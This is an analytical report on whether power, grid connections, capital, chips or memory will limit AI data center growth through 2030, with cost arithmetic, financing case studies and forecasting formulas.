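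Solar panels and batteries each add more than 20 GW of rated capacity a year, but they add far less capacity that grids can rely on. Solar output falls before the evening peak, and once a grid has enough four-hour batteries to cover short peaks, adding more batteries does little during longer peaks. Gas plants are more dependable, but their turbines and transformers now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. SemiAnalysis therefore expects less than 10 GW of new gas capacity in each of 2026 and 2027.

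The shortage already shows up in PJM, the largest US grid, which stretches from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. PJM's auction to secure capacity for 2027–28 fell about 6.5 GW short of its target.

Faster studies alone would not fix this. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a fast lane of the queue so the most valuable projects can go first. In PJM, however, about 57 GW of power projects have already completed their studies. Since 2020, developers there have abandoned 24 GW of projects that had signed connection agreements, largely because of problems with permits, equipment and financing.

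The US has enough energy over a whole year, but too little reliable capacity at peak hours and too few grid connections. A data center that can stop drawing power from the grid at peak hours doesn't add to the peak, and one with its own power plant can start operating without a grid connection.

### On-site gas

When xAI opened Colossus in Memphis in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. Many other companies have since chosen on-site gas. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counts 75 GW of firm equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centers, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026.

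A large gas turbine ordered from a manufacturer now will arrive after 2030. Developers have turned instead to piston engines, which more companies make and utilities seldom buy. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, uses more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each, or at least 2.1 GW of generation for 1.4 GW of IT power. The extra presumably covers cooling and allows for engines under repair. Some buyers take over another company's place in a turbine maker's order book. In one public case, the buyer paid 46% more than the original price, including all costs.

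A power plant for an off-grid site costs about $5 billion per GW of IT power, which adds 13% to Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per GW for everything else. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that an AI company could earn back the plant's cost in 20 days, but they assume that each gigawatt brings in $100 billion a year. If the owner instead rents out the chips at $2.40 an hour per H100-equivalent, a site with Abilene's compute per megawatt brings in about $26 billion per GW a year, and the plant costs about ten weeks' revenue.

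Getting the plant built and running is harder than paying for it. US air permits depend on how much a plant could pollute if it ran at full power all year. Most gas plants of this kind need a full review if they could emit more than 250 tons of any one pollutant a year, and that review can add years. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a plant with an illustrative emission rate, after pollution controls, would reach 250 tons of nitrogen oxides at about 259 MW. A gigawatt plant would have to emit much less per megawatt to avoid the review.

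Project Jupiter, an Oracle campus in New Mexico, shows how long this can take. The developer applied in November 2025 to build two separate gas plants, each with emissions just under the limit. It withdrew the applications in April 2026, after the state received 7,155 public comments and decided to hold a hearing. It switched to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and would emit 92% less nitrogen oxides. In August the state's supreme court paused the new permit process. The gas pipeline was also due in August 2026, but Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and the full 2.45 GW of power in mid-2028.

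xAI moved faster by choosing its state carefully. Colossus 2 is in Memphis, but its power plant is just across the border in Mississippi, which let the company run "temporary" turbines for up to 12 months without an air permit. Opponents are challenging that exemption in federal court. In March 2026, Mississippi approved a permanent plant of 1.2 GW.

Labor is also short. SemiAnalysis estimates that the US will lack 288,000 workers for data center construction in 2027, and power plants that use engines need many of the same electricians as the data centers. A plant running without the grid must also handle sudden changes in demand. At the first Colossus site, demand from the chips jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which can wear out turbine shafts. xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to smooth the demand.

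### Solar with batteries

Solar power needs no gas pipeline or turbine, and air permits are much easier to get. In the model by Newkirk and colleagues, off-grid solar with batteries was the fastest way to get power, at 27 cents per kWh in West Texas. Holbrook and colleagues describe a much smaller working example in Sparks, Nevada. The data center company Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run the site since June 2025 on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. The companies plan to expand it to 20 MW.

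Crusoe reported that power was available 99.2% of the time over seven months. At that rate, a site would be without power for 70 hours a year, compared with about 6 hours for the average US grid connection. That may still be good enough for AI, since Meta designs many of its AI data centers for only 99%. However, a gigawatt site would need a lot of land, solar panels and batteries. It would also need special equipment to handle short circuits, because panels and batteries can't produce the surge of current that normally trips a breaker.

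### Cutting demand at peak hours

Norris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that US grids could add 76 GW if data centers cut their yearly use by 0.25%. A data center could do this by disconnecting completely for 22 hours a year or halving its demand for 44 hours. According to Works in Progress, each interruption would last a few hours at most, so batteries could cover it.

Four-hour batteries cost about $1,300 per kilowatt, or $1,950 for an H100's 1.5 kilowatts. Annualized with Epoch AI's capital recovery factor for facilities, that is roughly $250 a year. Switching the chip off for 22 hours a year would lose $53 of rent at $2.40 an hour. Owners who can pause their work should therefore pause it, and buy batteries only if their customers need uninterrupted service.

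The cost is modest, but utilities and regulators have to allow such connections. Rules that ERCOT introduced in July 2026 let a site connect at full size before the utility has built all the new lines, as long as ERCOT can order it to use less power. For example, a 150 MW site might have to drop to 100 MW. A site that builds its own power plant can have 1,000 MW of equipment but agree never to draw more than 100 MW from the grid. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think flexible demand could free tens of gigawatts but doubt it will spread quickly, given the commercial and regulatory obstacles.

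Developers can also use the 76 GW only once. It would cover more than three years of new data centers at SemiAnalysis's 2026 rate but less than one year at its 2030 rate.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, gave a much higher figure in a March 2026 podcast interview. He said 20% of the US grid, or about 200 GW, could become available to data centers. His figure assumes that enough batteries or backup power plants are built first to cover peak demand, and he acknowledged that the regulation would not be easy.

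### Splitting a training run across sites

A company that can't get 10 GW in one place could build smaller data centers where power is available and train one model across all of them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from October 2025, works out an example with 23 sites in the eastern US. Each is near a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fiber-optic cable connects the sites.

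Every site holds a copy of the model. At each step of training, the sites divide up a batch of data, and each calculates how the model should change to perform better on its share. They then exchange and combine the results, update their copies and start on the next batch. The question is how much time the exchange adds:

1. The sites have about 3.7 million Nvidia chips with a combined peak of 2×10^22 FLOP/s. At 30% utilization, they can do 5×10^28 FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times as much as xAI used for Grok 4.
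2. The model trains on 2,000 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in batches of 1.1 billion. This takes 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each.
3. The model has 72 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Over links that carry 6 million gigabits per second, an exchange takes about 0.22 seconds, including 0.024 seconds for signals to travel through the fiber.
4. If no site can compute during the exchange, training takes about 5% longer, or 5 extra days.

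The links would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but the whole network would cost only $410 million. Epoch AI estimates that the buildings and racks would cost about $240 billion.

The result depends heavily on the batch size. The batch size of 1.1 billion tokens is an extrapolation, and the largest batches used to train DeepSeek-V3 had 63 million. With batches of that size, each step would take less than 0.3 seconds and the exchange could make training take up to 80% longer. Larger runs can use larger batches, so the slowdown for a 10 GW run would probably be smaller, but no one has trained a model at anywhere near this scale.

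Splitting a run makes it easier to find sites but doesn't increase the country's power supply. The gas plants in the example have spare capacity because they run mainly at peak hours. One of them, in Maryland, generates only 2% of what it could over a year. Data centers that relied on these plants would have to cut their demand at peak hours or find another source. Each would also need a connection, and requests for more than 200 MW take over 55 months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single campuses and to split runs mainly when they need more than 10 GW.

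### Moratoria

Several governments have stopped approving new data centers, at least temporarily. In July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, which lasts up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). It covers projects that need more than 50 MW. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that more than 12 GW of large projects, including data centers, were seeking grid connections in the state, and that legislators in 14 states had introduced bills to restrict data centers. A New York bill with strict new rules was on its way to the governor in early December, as Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*.

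Texas matters more for AI because developers plan to build so much data center capacity there. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott paused all new data center connections to the ERCOT grid until the operator completed an audit. The research firm BNEF warned that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of data centers and cost projects up to $15 billion, according to Sonal Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*. SemiAnalysis expects the whole country to add less than half of that capacity in 2026, though many of the delayed projects would not have connected for years even without the pause.

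In September, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). On-site gas plants need air permits, so such a pause can also delay developers who plan to do without the grid. ERCOT said it would finish the audit by December (DCD, *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*). In November, regulators resumed reviewing environmental permits (Scripps News, 2026, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). That pause lasted about two months, but developers now have to allow for another. In Virginia, the Loudoun County board also voted in September to pause new applications.

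### Is US power a bottleneck?

People who disagree about this often have different quantities, places and periods in mind:

| Source | Position | Quantity | Place | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | Power will be harder to get than money | 9 GW | One site | By June 2030 |
| Works in Progress | Grid connections are the main obstacle | 55-month median wait for power plants | US grids | 2023 onward |
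| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | The grid can't keep up, so on-site power will fill the gap | 15–20 GW a year of reliable grid capacity | All of the US | 2026 to 2030 |
| Epoch AI | Power will cause delays of months, not years | 100 GW for AI | All of the US | By 2030 |
| Dylan Patel | Chips are a bigger limit than power | Hundreds of GW from on-site plants | Mainly the US | By about 2030 |

Most of these positions are compatible. SemiAnalysis, for example, is pessimistic about the grid but still expects data center construction to speed up, because it thinks on-site plants will power well over half of new US data centers from 2028.

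The main disagreement is over how quickly companies can get around the grid. In Epoch AI's December 2025 newsletter, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain argued that AI companies' money would bring more power supply. Dylan Patel similarly argues that generators have much simpler supply chains than chips, and that developers can choose among many kinds of generators, including inefficient ones.

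Equipment makers have responded much as predicted. SemiAnalysis counts 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centers, up from 12 a year earlier. One, the engine maker INNIO, plans to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW a year by 2030. Developers have also relied more on off-grid power than Epoch AI expected. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation, but less than a year later OpenAI was about to open one.

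Other parts of Dylan Patel's case look weaker now. In March he said data centers had ordered hundreds of gigawatts of gas generation. His own company, SemiAnalysis, later counted at most 55 GW of firm orders for on-site AI power as of the end of that month, though he may have included less certain orders. He also suggested Texas as a place to avoid red tape, but the governor's first pause came five months later.

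### What companies have built so far

SemiAnalysis expects on-site plants to power about 3 GW of US data center IT capacity by the end of 2026. The 75 GW of orders would support about 50 GW of IT capacity if every project needed as much generation per watt of IT power as OpenAI's in Shackelford County. On that assumption, only about 6% of the ordered capacity will be running by then. A low share is normal at this stage because many of the orders are recent. But a firm order doesn't guarantee a working plant, and companies are already reselling turbines from failed projects.

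Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site capacity to grow by at least 100% a year for several years. If it doubles each year from 3 GW at the end of 2026, it will reach 12 GW at the end of 2028 and 48 GW at the end of 2030. If it triples each year, it will reach 27 GW at the end of 2028. SemiAnalysis forecasts 84 GW of new data centers in 2030 alone. The grid would supply only about 20 GW of that, so on-site capacity would have to more than double each year to supply the rest.

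OpenAI's Stargate program had 0.3 GW operating in April 2026, all at Abilene, and planned to have more than 9 GW by 2029, according to Epoch AI. Six other US sites were under construction. By late November, Abilene had 824 MW of IT power, or about 1.1 GW of facility power at a typical PUE. Starting from Abilene alone, Stargate would need to roughly double its capacity each year to reach 9 GW by the end of 2029.

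xAI holds the best-known speed record. By its own account, it built the first phase of Colossus, with about 140 MW, in 122 days. It started with an empty appliance factory and brought in its own turbines, so it avoided the two longest waits, for a building and for a grid connection. Even this pace is only 1.1 MW a day, at which 1 GW would take 2.4 years. xAI has since sped up. Between June and late November 2026, Colossus 2 added 300 MW of IT power, or nearly 2 MW a day.

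Lack of power still delayed some of the richest companies in 2026, as Amazon's stored racks show. But Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think many headlines about data center delays are overblown, and they forecast a record year for construction.

No site is close to the 9 GW that Pilz and colleagues project for June 2030. Colossus 2, the largest, needs about 1.6 GW of facility power at a typical PUE. To reach 9 GW on time, the largest site's power would have to grow by a factor of about 1.6 each year, which is also the rate that Epoch AI's projections imply for the largest sites now under construction.

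## How far money, chips and memory can keep growing

A forecast based on dollars assumes that companies can keep increasing their budgets. Until 2026, the biggest cloud companies as a group could pay for their data centers with cash from their businesses, but now they also need outside money.

### Spending passes cash flow

In June 2026, Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investing any. Since the spring of 2023, capital spending had grown about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If both trends continued, spending would pass cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, or between the second and fourth quarters depending on where the cash flow trend starts.

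The five companies' spending did pass their cash flow. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, reports that they spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and generated $542.9 billion in cash flow, the first such shortfall in data going back to 2011. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that spending passed cash flow in the second quarter. The table shows free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending). Oracle's figure covers June to August and comes from Oracle (2026). The others come from Yicai (2026), a Chinese business outlet.

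| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | When Epoch AI's trends cross |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | Around mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | Early 2027 |
| Oracle | −$5 billion | Already crossed |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | Third quarter of 2028 |
| All five | −$31 billion | Third quarter of 2026 |

Meta's capital spending passed its operating cash flow a year earlier than its trend suggested, and Alphabet's did so three quarters early. Some of this is temporary. Alphabet, for example, paid a $5.2 billion EU fine, though it would have had a shortfall even without the fine. But Ehsan's figures imply that the five companies' capital spending doubled in a year while their operating cash flow rose 29%, so the gap opened faster than the trends suggested.

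Negative free cash flow does not by itself limit spending. All five companies are profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a server over its life. Meta still has over $82 billion in cash and securities, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026).

But the gap between spending and cash flow would soon become very large. Suppose both are $750 billion in 2026, and spending keeps growing 70% a year while cash flow grows 23%. The companies would then need about $350 billion from other sources in 2027 and $1 trillion in 2028. Advisor Perspectives reports that they issued $136 billion of debt in 2025 and nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026. Borrowing at the 2026 pace would cover the 2027 gap but only about 40% of the 2028 gap.

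S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts slower growth. Its $1.3 trillion total covers the same five companies plus SpaceX. For 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports plans totaling as much as $828 billion, excluding Oracle. A 2027 total near $1.3 trillion would therefore mean growth of less than 57%. The rating agency expects all six companies to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and doesn't project a recovery until 2029. In its models, it generally assumes that spending growth slows from 2028. Extending the 70% trend to 2030 assumes that investors will fund much more than S&P expects.

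### What changes when outsiders pay

The companies first cut share buybacks, from $81.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $13.6 billion in the same period of 2026. That freed $68 billion, a saving they can't repeat. They have also raised new money. Oracle sold $20 billion of stock in one quarter, and in October Microsoft sold dollar bonds for the first time since 2017, raising $25 billion.

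Once a company depends on outside money, the return that investors demand affects how much compute it can afford. In Epoch AI's model of a 1 GW site, the cost of capital is 9% a year. At 12%, the yearly capital charge rises to about 26% of the upfront cost for servers and 15% for the building. This adds $0.8 billion to the site's yearly cost, which is more than its entire electricity bill of $0.59 billion.

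Investors can also change their minds much faster than a utility can build a power line. Meta's shares fell 7% in October after it raised the low end of its spending plans, and Alphabet's fell more than 12% after its results. On October 30, the Nasdaq 100 lost over $1 trillion of market value, partly because of worries about AI spending and a poor forecast from Intel.

These falls haven't yet led to smaller budgets. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion. Only Microsoft had lowered its plans since July, by $5 billion, because other companies were late delivering data center capacity.

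### How lenders paid for Anthropic's chips

AI developers such as Anthropic have far less cash flow than the cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic got almost $50 billion of infrastructure financed anyway. About $35 billion of this pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems:

1. Anthropic commits to lease the systems for five years.
2. A company created for this deal borrows $34.5 billion from investors and buys the systems in stages as they are delivered.
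3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps Google develop the chips, can take over the lease or have the systems sold. It then covers the remaining losses on most of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

The investors hold three kinds of debt:

| Debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, repaid before B | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
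| A2, repaid before B | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Data center buildings are financed similarly. Five projects borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent them and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The debt comes to $10.60 per watt, nearly 90% of the $12 per watt that Epoch AI gives as a typical construction cost.

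Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the program in November 2025. Investors arranged much of the financing before its revenue rose sharply in 2026. Epoch AI therefore concludes that finance is unlikely to be the limit on frontier compute in the near term. AI companies don't need to have the money themselves if investors will lend against their promises to pay.

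This is good evidence that investors will lend, but mostly to projects backed by a stronger company. They lent only $4.5 billion, or 9% of the total, without support from Broadcom or Google. Even with Google's support, one of the data center projects pays 7.75% interest. The 8.5% rate on the B debt doesn't show what investors would charge to lend ten times as much on the same terms.

The limit may therefore become how much supporters can guarantee. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same structure for more than 20 GW by 2028. If each gigawatt needed as much support as the whole first deal, about $29 billion, the guarantees could reach $580 billion. The real figure would be lower, because the first deal covers more than 1 GW and Broadcom's exposure shrinks as Anthropic pays. The guarantees are also riskier than they look individually. If demand for AI collapsed, Anthropic might stop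 paying just as used TPUs lost their value and Broadcom's and Google's own AI businesses suffered.

Anthropic is a favorable case too. Its annualized revenue passed $47 billion by May 2026, and a slower-growing company might not get such terms.

### Is capital the main bottleneck?

*Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, which The Information published as partner content rather than ordinary reporting, describes a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. It argues that companies need chips immediately but may take years to finance and build the infrastructure for them.

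The executives' statements were more moderate than the headline. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said that capital markets will always fund construction for customers with good credit ratings. Charles Fisher of Lambda said that lenders worry about how quickly chips lose value and about reliance on a few big customers. He said the mismatch between construction and demand may be "less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem". Nebius was able to use Meta's credit because Meta promised to buy any capacity that Nebius couldn't sell to others.

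These accounts fit the Anthropic case quite well. Companies with strong customers or guarantors can raise capital, while those without them find it harder. A lack of money can therefore hold back a small cloud company even when the industry as a whole is short of something else.

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing also suggest that it lacked compute more than money. In the third quarter of 2026, it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company mainly blamed compute bought under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term deals. It spent $5 billion on such compute that quarter, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), so a price about 11% lower would have eliminated the loss. Anthropic ended the quarter with $146.6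 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it evidently had the money but couldn't get enough of the cheaper compute soon enough.

The filing also disclosed about $895 billion of future commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives the timing:

| Part of the commitments | Amount |
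|---|---|
| Due in the 12 months from October 2026 | $69.8 billion |
| Due by the end of 2030, including those 12 months | $447.5 billion |
| Due after 2030, nearly all by 2045 | $448 billion |
| Part of the total that is conditional or can be ended early | $213.8 billion |

An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

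The payments for the first 12 months are about equal to Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, they average $116 billion a year. Anthropic could cover the first year from its cash and credit, but the later payments depend on revenue growth or new investment. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that some of the contracts require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity, while its customers can leave at any time.

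An AI developer's compute also depends on its suppliers' finances. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Some of its conditional capacity depends on suppliers getting their own financing. If lenders stopped funding those suppliers, Anthropic could be short of compute even if it had the money to pay for it.

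In the longer run, the size of the economy limits spending. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Once OpenAI and Anthropic can no longer increase their share of the industry's compute, the industry would have to triple its spending every year for their compute to grow fourfold a year, even with the usual 30% annual gain in price-performance. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $3 trillion in 2028 and over $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

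### From wafers to memory

Chips can be scarce even when money and power are plentiful. An AI chip is made in stages, and a shortage at any stage limits the output of finished chips.

A foundry, usually Taiwan's TSMC, makes the processors on round slices of silicon called wafers and then cuts them into separate pieces, or dies. Memory makers stack thin memory dies on top of each other to make high-bandwidth memory, which can supply data fast enough to keep a processor busy. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it on a large scale. In advanced packaging, a factory then mounts the processor dies and memory stacks side by side and joins them with very dense wiring. The number of finished chips is the smallest of three numbers:

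chips = min(processor dies / dies per chip, packaging capacity, memory stacks / stacks per chip)

Nvidia's B200 has two processor dies and eight memory stacks. Suppose that in one quarter suppliers can provide 2.6 million dies, packaging for 1.2 million chips and 8 million memory stacks. The dies are enough for 1.3 million chips, but the memory is enough for only 1 million, so more dies or packaging would not increase output. With 10 million stacks, packaging would become the limit, at 1.2 million chips.

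The amount of memory needed per unit of computing power is hard to reduce. The B200 is 2.27 times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits and has 2.4 times as much high-bandwidth memory (192 GB instead of 80 GB), so it uses slightly more memory for each FLOP/s. In contrast, it does about 60% more computation per watt. If both trends continue, memory makers will have to increase their output for AI chips about as fast as the industry adds computing power, while electricity supply can grow more slowly.

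High-bandwidth memory also competes with ordinary memory for factory space, and it uses about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte. When memory makers produce more of it for AI chips, they have less capacity to make the ordinary memory used in phones, personal computers and AI servers themselves, and new factories take years to build.

By June 2026, shortages of memory and packaging were affecting access to AI chips and the price of cloud computing, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026). Rising memory prices also made servers more expensive. How much this reduces compute per dollar depends on memory's share of a server's price. If that share is 15% and memory prices double, the server costs 15% more and a dollar buys 13% less compute.

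### How fast chip supply is growing

Chip production has grown quickly despite these limits. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power installed in 2025 was 2.7 times as much as in 2024. It expected total capacity to roughly triple again in 2026.

Not all the chips sold are running, because installing them takes time. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were operating if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Counting chip sales as working compute could therefore overstate it by 25–67%.

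Demand has grown even faster than supply. The price of an hour of GPU time rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI attributes the rise mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic. The higher price doesn't show that chips were the limit everywhere, since Amazon had racks in storage that it couldn't power. Research firms at an industry forum in October named power, construction speed, immature technology and funding as further obstacles (Liu, 2026, *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles*).

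### How each shortage changes a forecast

A shortage of chips or memory affects the two kinds of forecast differently from a shortage of money or power:

| What is scarce | Forecast from dollars | Forecast from watts |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Falls with the budget | Stays the same, so it is too high |
| Power | Falls only slightly as electricity gets more expensive, so it is too high | Falls with the available power |
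| Chips or memory | Falls if the forecaster uses the higher price per FLOP/s | Stays the same, so it is too high |

For example, a developer with $38 billion and 1 GW of IT power has exactly enough money to use all of that power at Epoch AI's prices. If servers and networking cost 16% more, in line with the price increases expected on Nvidia's systems, a gigawatt costs $42.2 billion, and the developer can afford only 0.9 GW. The dollar forecast falls by 10%, while the watt forecast stays at a full gigawatt of working chips.

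If suppliers ration chips, price alone doesn't determine how much compute the developer can get. If it receives only 70% of the chips it ordered, it has 30% less compute than planned, even at the same price. Neither forecast accounts for this shortage, which leaves the developer with unused money and power. The minimum rule then needs its third term, for chips.

For the industry as a whole, a chip shortage also changes what a dollar forecast can predict. Price-performance is then partly a result of how much money buyers are competing with:

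growth in price-performance = growth in computing power sold / growth in spending

If spending grows 1.7 times in a year but factories can deliver only 1.5 times as much computing power, FLOP/s per dollar falls by 12%. A forecaster who expected the usual 30% improvement would have predicted 2.2 times as much computing power as the year before. One company can still get more chips by outbidding its competitors, so its budget still helps predict its own compute. If every company raises its budget, they mostly pay more for the same chips until new factories open.

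## How the choice changes projected growth and bottleneck dates

Two forecasts that start from Colossus in March 2025 can differ threefold on the largest cluster's compute five years later if one extends the growth in spending and the other assumes a power shortage. Pilz and colleagues found that, for leading clusters, hardware cost grew 1.9 times a year, price-performance 1.32 times and energy efficiency 1.34 times. The comparison below uses those trends and assumes that power grows 1.5 times a year, an illustrative figure for a shortage.

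growth in compute from money = 1.9 × 1.32 = 2.5 times a year

growth in compute from power = 1.5 × 1.34 = 2.0 times a year

| March | Money | Compute from money (FLOP/s) | Power | Compute from power (FLOP/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $7 billion | 2.0×10^20 | 300 MW | 2.0×10^20 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | $13 billion | 5.0×10^20 | 450 MW | 4.0×10^20 | 1.2 |
| 2027 | $25 billion | 1.3×10^21 | 675 MW | 8.1×10^20 | 1.6 |
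| 2028 | $48 billion | 3.2×10^21 | 1.0 GW | 1.6×10^21 | 1.9 |
| 2029 | $91 billion | 7.9×10^21 | 1.5 GW | 3.3×10^21 | 2.4 |
| 2030 | $173 billion | 2.0×10^22 | 2.3 GW | 6.6×10^21 | 3.0 |

The money forecast's cluster would need 6.9 GW in 2030. If only 2.3 GW is available, the developer can spend just $57 billion of its $173 billion at that site. At this pace of growth, the threefold power gap delays reaching 2×10^22 FLOP/s by 19 months, from March 2030 to October 2031.

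The result depends heavily on the assumed growth in power:

| Growth in power per year | Growth in compute per year | Compute in 2030 relative to the money forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.0 times | 0.33 |
| 1.6 times | 2.1 times | 0.46 |
| 1.87 times | 2.5 times | 1.0 |
| 2.3 times | 3.1 times | 2.8 |

The 1.6 is the rate that Epoch AI's projections imply for the largest sites now under construction, and the 2.3 is how fast the record for IT power has grown since mid-2024. At 2.3, the forecast based on watts is higher than the one based on dollars, so money becomes the limit.

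Using Epoch AI's newest estimate of price-performance growth, 49% a year instead of 32%, would raise the money-based forecast for 2030 by a factor of 1.8.

### From growth rates to dates

A forecaster can calculate when a trend will reach a limit:

years to a ceiling = ln(ceiling ÷ present level) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

A 5 GW limit on any single site would be 16.7 times the 300 MW of Colossus. If the largest site's power grows 2.0 times a year, it would reach that limit in ln(16.7) ÷ ln(2.0) = 4.1 years. In a 2024 study of what could limit AI training, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI put 5 GW at the top of the range they considered likely for a single site by 2030.

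| Ceiling | Starting level | Yearly growth | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GW | 300 MW, March 2025 | 2.3 times | 3.4 | July 2028 |
| 5 GW | 300 MW, March 2025 | 2.0 times | 4.1 | April 2029 |
| 5 GW | 300 MW, March 2025 | 1.5 times | 6.9 | Early 2032 |
| $200 billion | $7 billion, March 2025 | 1.9 times | 5.2 | June 2030 |
| 5 GW | 1.6 GW, November 2026 | 2.3 times | 1.4 | Spring 2028 |
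| 5 GW | 1.6 GW, November 2026 | 1.6 times | 2.4 | Spring 2029 |

At historical growth rates, the largest site reaches 5 GW about a year before its cost reaches $200 billion, but the order depends on where the ceilings are. Cost reaches $200 billion in 5.2 years, by which time power growing 2.0 times a year from 300 MW reaches about 11 GW. If a site could get more power than that, the $200 billion limit would come first. But $200 billion is not a known limit either, since the five largest cloud companies together spent far more than that in the first nine months of 2026.

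Even rounding the growth rate changes the projection. Pilz and colleagues say that power grows 2.0 times a year and also that it doubles every 13 months, which is 1.9 times a year. Over the five and a quarter years to June 2030, doubling every 13 months gives 8.6 GW, in line with their published 9 GW, while doubling every year gives 11.4 GW.

An error in the starting level shifts the date by a fixed amount:

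shift in years = ln(size of the error) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

IT power and facility power differ by a factor of about 1.3, so confusing them moves the projected bottleneck date by about four months if growth is 2.3 times a year. Confusing a single site with the whole fleet moves it by years. Near the end of 2025, the largest site had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, while chipmakers had sold 20.2 million worldwide, or 43 times as many. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) puts growth in the world total at 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, the largest site would take 3.2 years to reach the size of the 2025 fleet.

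This mistake is hard to notice because the record for compute at a single site has also doubled every seven months. But a single site holds only a small share of the total. Even the 13 large US sites that Epoch AI tracked in late 2025 had only 2.5 million H100-equivalents combined, about 15% of the roughly 15 million that it then estimated customers had received.

In these examples, using power instead of money as the limit delays the projected date for a given amount of compute by 19 months. Lowering the growth rate of power from 2.3 to 1.6 times a year delays the projected 5 GW site by a year, and mistaking the power of a whole fleet for that of a single site shifts the date by about three years.

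### What published forecasts extrapolate

Besides the 2024 study and the work of Pilz and colleagues, Epoch AI published two forecasts in 2025 that start from money. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* extrapolates investment in the hardware for the largest training run. The other, an article on lead times (the time between planning a project and getting results), extrapolates the dollar value of one company's compute.

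| Forecast | What it extends | Result | What slows growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 study | Training compute, 4 times a year | 2×10^29 FLOP and 6 GW for one run in 2030 | Power first, then chips |
| Pilz and colleagues, 2025 | Cost and power of leading clusters | $200 billion and 9 GW for one site in 2030 | Power |
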